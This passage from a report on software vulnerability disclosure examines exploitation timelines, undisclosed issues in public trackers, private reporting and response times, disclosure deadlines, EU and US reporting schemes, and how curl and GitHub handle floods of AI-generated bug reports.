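A much larger VulnCheck sample, reported in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), contains 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, including 28 in AI products. The median delay between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

The time to exploitation varied widely around the median. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23% of the vulnerabilities were exploited on or before the day the CVE appeared, and another 15% within the following 31 days. About 30% took more than a year. The AI products on VulnCheck's list include Langflow, Flowise, LiteLLM, PraisonAI and OpenClaw, but the report doesn't give a separate median for them.

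These figures don't contradict Sysdig's, because the samples are different. Sysdig wrote about a few serious flaws that anyone on the internet could exploit without a password. VulnCheck included every vulnerability newly known to be exploited, even if its CVE was years old. Sysdig also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project covering more than 83,000 CVEs, which puts the median delay in 2024 at just hours. The two medians are so far apart that it's worth checking how each sample was chosen before quoting either.

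Both medians also exclude the great majority of vulnerabilities, which nobody is known to have exploited. VulnCheck's 495 cases equal 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same half-year. Roughly 200 vulnerabilities were exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although the number of CVEs had grown sharply. The increase in published CVEs has not so far brought more early attacks, but evidence of exploitation often takes time to emerge.

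Some of the 23% exploited on or before the CVE date may still have been attacked after the flaw was made public. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the CVE date as a rough guide to when defenders learn of a vulnerability, but an advisory can come out earlier. Marimo's flaw had no CVE when the first attacker arrived, even though the advisory had been public for almost ten hours, so VulnCheck's measure places that attack before disclosure.

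The existing data shows that attackers can act within hours of a detailed advisory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a reproducer or show how much faster attackers would be with working code. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare similar flaws published with and without a reproducer, using decoys that were already running when the information came out.

### Public issues that warn nobody

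A vulnerability can also be public without the software's users knowing. In *Beyond CVEs*, Simion, van der Horst and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the issue trackers of four large C++ projects: ClickHouse, OpenCV, Bitcoin and gRPC. They trained a classifier on old bug reports from the Chromium browser and ran it on 41,181 issues, of which it flagged 640 as related to security. None of the four projects is an agent platform, but the method would work on one.

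An expert who administers CVE assignments then reviewed the 232 flagged issues from gRPC, a library that lets programs communicate, and judged that 52 could plausibly qualify for a CVE. The US National Vulnerability Database listed only 11 CVEs for the whole project, and none matched the 52. The maintainers had put their own security label on just three.

Such issues may give users the worst of both arrangements. Attackers can read the description, while users who rely on CVE alerts hear nothing.

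Simion and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone had exploited these vulnerabilities, so the study can't show that the public issues led to attacks. Most were moderately severe, with an average score of 5.3 out of 10. The researchers suspect that people report the more serious ones privately. If so, the gRPC tracker already works somewhat like curl's severity rule, though nobody decided that it should and users don't get the warnings they need.

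The estimate of 52 is also uncertain, because it comes from one expert's judgement of one project and the classifier missed three issues that already had CVEs. Still, the study gives projects a good reason to run a similar search on their public issue trackers and publish advisories for any vulnerabilities they overlooked. Those issues are already public, so keeping quiet would not hide them from attackers.

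### What users gain from publication

Khan's post prompted a fix and also warned Cline's users to turn off automatic updates and avoid new versions of the command-line tool until Cline had dealt with the risk. Anyone who followed this advice would not have installed the unauthorised package. But Cline told Khan on 11 February that its users didn't need to do anything. Its maintainers wrongly believed they had revoked every exposed token.

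Advisories for other AI products gave similar help. Someone running Marimo could block access to its terminal before installing the update, but only if they knew the terminal was the problem. Sysdig acknowledges that defenders need this detail and that it is equally useful to attackers. A vaguer advisory might delay some attacks, but it would leave users unsure what to block.

According to Sysdig, organisations take a median of about 20 days to deploy a patch, whereas Marimo's first attacker needed about ten hours. Temporary workarounds are therefore an important part of an advisory, especially for products such as Langflow that hold keys to other services.

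Delays this short strengthen the case for keeping a vulnerability secret until a fix exists, since attackers could probably use a detailed public issue just as quickly. PraisonAI's users came close to that situation, because the newest version on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python software, was still vulnerable when the advisory appeared. Maintainers can avoid this by publishing the advisory only after checking that users can download the fixed version.

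## Do private reports get answered?

Keeping a vulnerability secret until a fix exists protects users only if somebody is working on the fix. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone is. Ulises Gascón points out in Alpha-Omega's maintainer guide, *Handling Your First GHSA*, that a private report on GitHub leaves no public trace. If the project's administrators overlook it, nobody else will notice.

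The chance of overlooking a private report is growing. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, writes that more projects are enabling private reporting and that researchers are using it "at record scale". Gascón cites a count of 88,601 CVEs by 29 October 2026, more than double the number on the same date in 2025. Many concern open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers check the reports and write the fixes.

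### What a maintainer owes a reporter

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the traditional bargain between reporters and maintainers. The reporter tells the maintainers something they didn't know and keeps it confidential while they prepare a fix. In return, the maintainers acknowledge the report quickly, investigate it, keep the reporter informed and give credit. Filippo Valsorda taught this to new members of the Go programming language's security team, but now thinks the bargain no longer holds. Attackers and maintainers can both run a language model that finds bugs about as well as most researchers. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and Valsorda doubts that strangers can help with that.

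This argument is strongest against unverified findings. A maintainer can run a reproducer without trusting the person who sent it, so a good live exploit report provides some of the checking that Valsorda considers scarce. Valsorda also traces the old duty to maintainers' responsibility for their users, who are still harmed if a valid report goes unread.

CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK kept to the traditional view in their July 2026 guide. They wrote it for software manufacturers and online services, and acknowledged that expectations vary for open-source maintainers. Volunteers running an agent project could follow some of the advice with almost no effort, but other parts assume a paid team.

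| Recommendation | Fit for a volunteer-run agent project |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge reports within a set time, such as two to three business days | Good if reports are few; a busy project should promise a longer time that it can keep |
| Keep security reports out of customer support | Good; GitHub's private form does this |
| Promise not to take legal action over good-faith research | Good; the guide includes sample wording |
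| Look for other examples of the same mistake | Good; this can prevent later reports |
| Send reporters regular updates | Poor at a dozen reports a day |
| Release fixes outside the normal schedule if necessary | Reasonable for severe flaws |
| Assign a CVE to every vulnerability, including those found internally | Heavy work for a project with several advisories a day |

CISA and its partners advise suppliers not to assume, when they assess risk, that customers have followed the hardening instructions. This advice conflicts with position two. OpenClaw rejects some reports because the owner ignored such instructions, for example by exposing the gateway to the internet. Volunteers may need to limit what they promise, but they could still follow the advice when rating the reports they accept.

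Bressers (2026) argues in *Dear Open Source Developers* that volunteers owe strangers nothing, because open-source licences supply the software "as is". Bressers also explains that embargoes are so tiring because maintainers can't put the fix in the public repository, run their usual automated tests on it or ask the community to review it, and they have to remember who knows what about each bug. Large companies employ teams for this and still make mistakes.

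Volunteers can reasonably refuse embargoes if they say so in advance. Advertising a private channel and ignoring it is worse than having none, because the reporter waits for an answer and warns nobody. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, gave fair notice when it paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026. According to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026), the team continued to monitor for emergencies, and none occurred.

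### When a reporter may publish

CISA and its partners don't prescribe a publication deadline. A supplier can set a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation. Many researchers begin with 90 days, which Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, helped make standard. CERT/CC has traditionally used 45 days.

| Who set the period | Usual limit | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
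| Linux kernel | 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | When a fix is ready |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First attempt to contact the vendor |
| Transluce | 60 days, unless both sides agree to more | Notice to the developer |
| OpenStack | Up to 90 days | The private report |
| Project Zero, 2021 policy | 90 days | The private report |

A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. If a kernel fix takes two months to write, the kernel's seven-day period will end later than CERT/CC's 45-day period. Project Zero's policy allowed only seven days for a flaw that attackers were already using. If the vendor met the usual 90-day deadline, the team withheld the technical details for another 30 days so that users could update.

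Ninety days is a reasonable wait when a vendor is working on a fix, but it does little for users when the vendor doesn't respond. Adnan Khan published the Cline flaw after 39 days without a useful reply. A 90-day wait would have ended on 1 April, six weeks after someone released the unauthorised package.

GitHub accepts publication when a maintainer hasn't responded, but doesn't specify how long a reporter should wait. A reporter could send a reminder after a week, try another contact, and approach a coordinator after two or three weeks, while still counting any disclosure deadline from the first report. Evidence of attacks would justify moving faster. The reporter could also publish a workaround first and hold back the reproducer.

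A vendor's failure to respond is as good a reason to bring in a coordinator as a shared or disputed flaw. CERT/CC often deals with small or new vendors that have no team to handle reports, and finds that many are surprised by the process. CISA and its partners suggest that a coordinator could replace a supplier's own programme by answering researchers, assessing reports and assigning CVEs. A small agent project could name a coordinator in its policy from the start, if the coordinator agrees. The agencies recommend checking the terms first, since some programmes use non-disclosure agreements to stop researchers from publishing.

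### Europe's reporting deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines that the manufacturer can't negotiate, but they concern reports to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a single online platform. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) sets out three steps:

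- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
- a full notification within 72 hours of learning about it;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

Severe security incidents follow the same first two steps, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

Suppose a company that sells an agent platform learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are using it to steal keys. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. But a reproducer alone doesn't start any of these deadlines, so the company could ignore submission B, the working web page, for months without missing one.

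The act has separate rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Their duties don't begin until 11 December 2027, so as of December 2026 only manufacturers have to report. OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation group that works on open-source security, expects most of the open-source community to come under the steward rules.

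The law may affect volunteer maintainers sooner than that. A manufacturer might trace an exploited vulnerability to an open-source agent library in its product. The manufacturer would still be responsible for the report, but it would have less than three days to collect the facts and might ask the library's maintainers for help. The maintainers have no deadline of their own, but they need a mailbox that somebody reads, because the manufacturer's message may be the first they hear of an attack.

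The act also lets anyone report vulnerabilities voluntarily, but the platform did not offer this when it opened in September.

### The US clearinghouse

The US government has tried to reduce duplicated work. In July 2026, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability findings created under President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and that open-source software providers are taking part.

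According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order gives the clearinghouse three jobs: coordinating scanning so that members don't get in each other's way, confirming the vulnerabilities they find, and setting priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. If this works, a maintainer could receive one checked report instead of several unchecked ones about the same bug.

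The White House announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. The clearinghouse runs on the government's existing powers, and the announcement sets no deadline for vendors to answer reports. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* noted that it wasn't open to the public at launch and that its workings were unclear. WaterISAC, the water industry's security group, said in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that its members could apply by email to take part. A researcher working alone who finds a bug in an agent platform would still do better to contact the maintainers, and then CERT/CC or CISA if nobody replies.

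### How long reporters wait

curl set a high standard for replies. In September 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, reported that somebody on the security team answered each report within an hour on average. The team had seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took anywhere from a few hours to several days.

A fast first reply doesn't guarantee anything further. *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes a flaw that one of the company's engineers found in a tool by Expo, which makes software for building mobile apps. An Expo employee replied within a day, which would have met CISA's standard for acknowledging reports, and promised to forward the report. Trail of Bits sent two reminders over the next year and heard nothing more, so it didn't know whether Expo had accepted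 the bug or fixed it.

*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024), based on a survey of 80 maintainers and interviews with 22, found that some maintainers ignored vulnerability reports altogether, even though their projects had been vulnerable before. The samples are too small to show how common this is.

For AI software, the evidence is mostly individual cases such as Cline's. The best available figures on outcomes come from OpenClaw, whose maintainers had reached a decision on 98% of the private reports they counted in early 2026. But those figures don't show how long reporters waited or whether they got a useful explanation. Vendors without a public channel would not appear in any measure of reply times.

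Projects could fill this gap by publishing the median time to a first human reply and the median time to a decision. The second would expose cases like Expo's if undecided reports stayed in the calculation. GitHub could calculate similar figures for agent platforms as a group without revealing any bugs.

### Fixes without an announcement

A vendor may release a fix without mentioning the vulnerability, which is called a silent fix. CISA and its partners advise against this, citing CERT/CC's view that far fewer users install a fix if the vendor doesn't describe it clearly.

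Maintainers can keep a flaw's details secret for a while without fixing it silently. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a week ahead that curl's next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them high severity. The maintainers had moved the release up by a few weeks because of that flaw, and they withheld its details until the fix was out. Administrators had time to plan an update, and attackers learned only that curl contained a serious flaw.

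Users of a hosted AI service have no update to install, but they may still need an announcement. If a hosted agent has been leaking stored keys, the stolen keys will still work after the agent is fixed. Users have to replace them, and they won't know to do so unless the operator tells them.

A public record can also fail to reach the people who need it. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found CVEs missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, mostly because of processing bottlenecks, so anyone who checked only that database would have missed those vulnerabilities. After the researchers told MITRE, 12 of the missing records were added immediately.

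### Why curl stopped paying

curl's bounty began in April 2019 and ended on 31 January 2026. In daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Most submissions had turned out not to be security problems, yet several people might have to examine each one. AI tools had made it easy to write a convincing report about a bug that didn't exist, and the bounty gave people a reason to try their luck.

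Maintainers' workload grows quickly with the number of reports. If three maintainers each spend two hours on a report, three or four reports a week take about 21 hours. Ten reports a day would take 420 hours a week, the full-time work of more than ten people.

The maintainers also moved their reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub when they ended the bounty. They moved it back within a month, and daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the switch to GitHub a mistake.

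By early April, the fabricated reports had stopped. Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn that curl was instead getting a growing number of very good reports, almost all made with AI. Many described real bugs that the maintainers didn't consider security problems. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI models are probably the main reason, because Linux kernel maintainers noticed a similar improvement that spring without ending a bounty.

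Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. In October, curl received about ten new reports a day for a week or so, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 2026). People advised the maintainers to ignore the "AI slop", but Stenberg rejected the idea. Some of the reports describe real vulnerabilities, so somebody has to read them all.

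curl then opened its low- and medium-severity reports to the public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains what happens to one that arrives privately anyway. The maintainers close it, disclose it and ask the reporter to submit it again on GitHub. People who send a report in confidence should therefore know that curl may publish it before there is a fix. In exchange, the maintainers get help. They mark each new public report for assessment, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is, as *Scrutinize our assessments* describes.

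Some organisations now check their AI findings before sending them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects, or about 16 each. Reducing the number of findings before they reach maintainers saves maintainers the most time.

curl has also signed up for a free scan by Anthropic. On 5 November it received a single email about 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one of medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Each vulnerability came with a reproducer and many with a proposed patch, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports. This was a lot of work at once, but Stenberg expected that other people would otherwise have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

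### What filters do to honest newcomers

Maintainers have responded to the volume of reports by asking reporters for more evidence. OpenClaw, for example, requires a working proof of concept and the exact lines of code at fault. Such a rule used to filter out people who hadn't tested their claims. AI tools can now write the proof of concept too, as curl's 45 findings show, so the rule stops fewer automated reports than it once did, while still excluding honest users who can't program.

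Asking for a proposed fix has a similar drawback, because a bad patch gives the maintainers something else to review. Stenberg complained in October that some people were submitting AI-written changes they didn't seem to understand. The curl project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time. Making a fix compulsory would invite more patches from people who can't explain them, though a fix is still welcome from someone who can.

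Limits on submissions affect newcomers less directly. Since October 2026, GitHub has limited how many new private reports an account can file per day, both to a single project and across the site. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, notes that GitHub hasn't published these limits. Reporters who reach a limit can still comment on their existing reports.

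For a newcomer with one bug, the default limit of ten reports a day for the whole project is a greater risk than a personal cap, which they will hardly ever reach. At the rate OpenClaw received reports in early 2026, the project-wide limit would keep the form closed for part of most days, and an impatient newcomer might post the exploit publicly. Maintainers can exempt trusted researchers from the limits, but a newcomer won't be among them. A busy project should therefore list a second private contact for people who find the form closed.

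Bug bounties can also become harder to enter. GitHub split its bounty program into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

curl has a gentler rule that a beginner can follow. It asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated text. A determined spammer can get around this, but an honest reporter needs no special skill to comply. The policy also promises that a human will acknowledge each report and that the team will explain any rejection, so a newcomer whose first report fails can learn how to write a better one.

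Projects could also have more people read the reports. Since November, organisations on GitHub have been able to let people handle private reports without making them administrators, as GitHub's *Security advisory permissions are now generally available* (2026) explains. An agent project could recruit a few volunteers to ask newcomers for missing details and reproduce the fault for them. To reduce the risk of leaks, the owner can limit each volunteer to particular repositories and withhold permission to publish.
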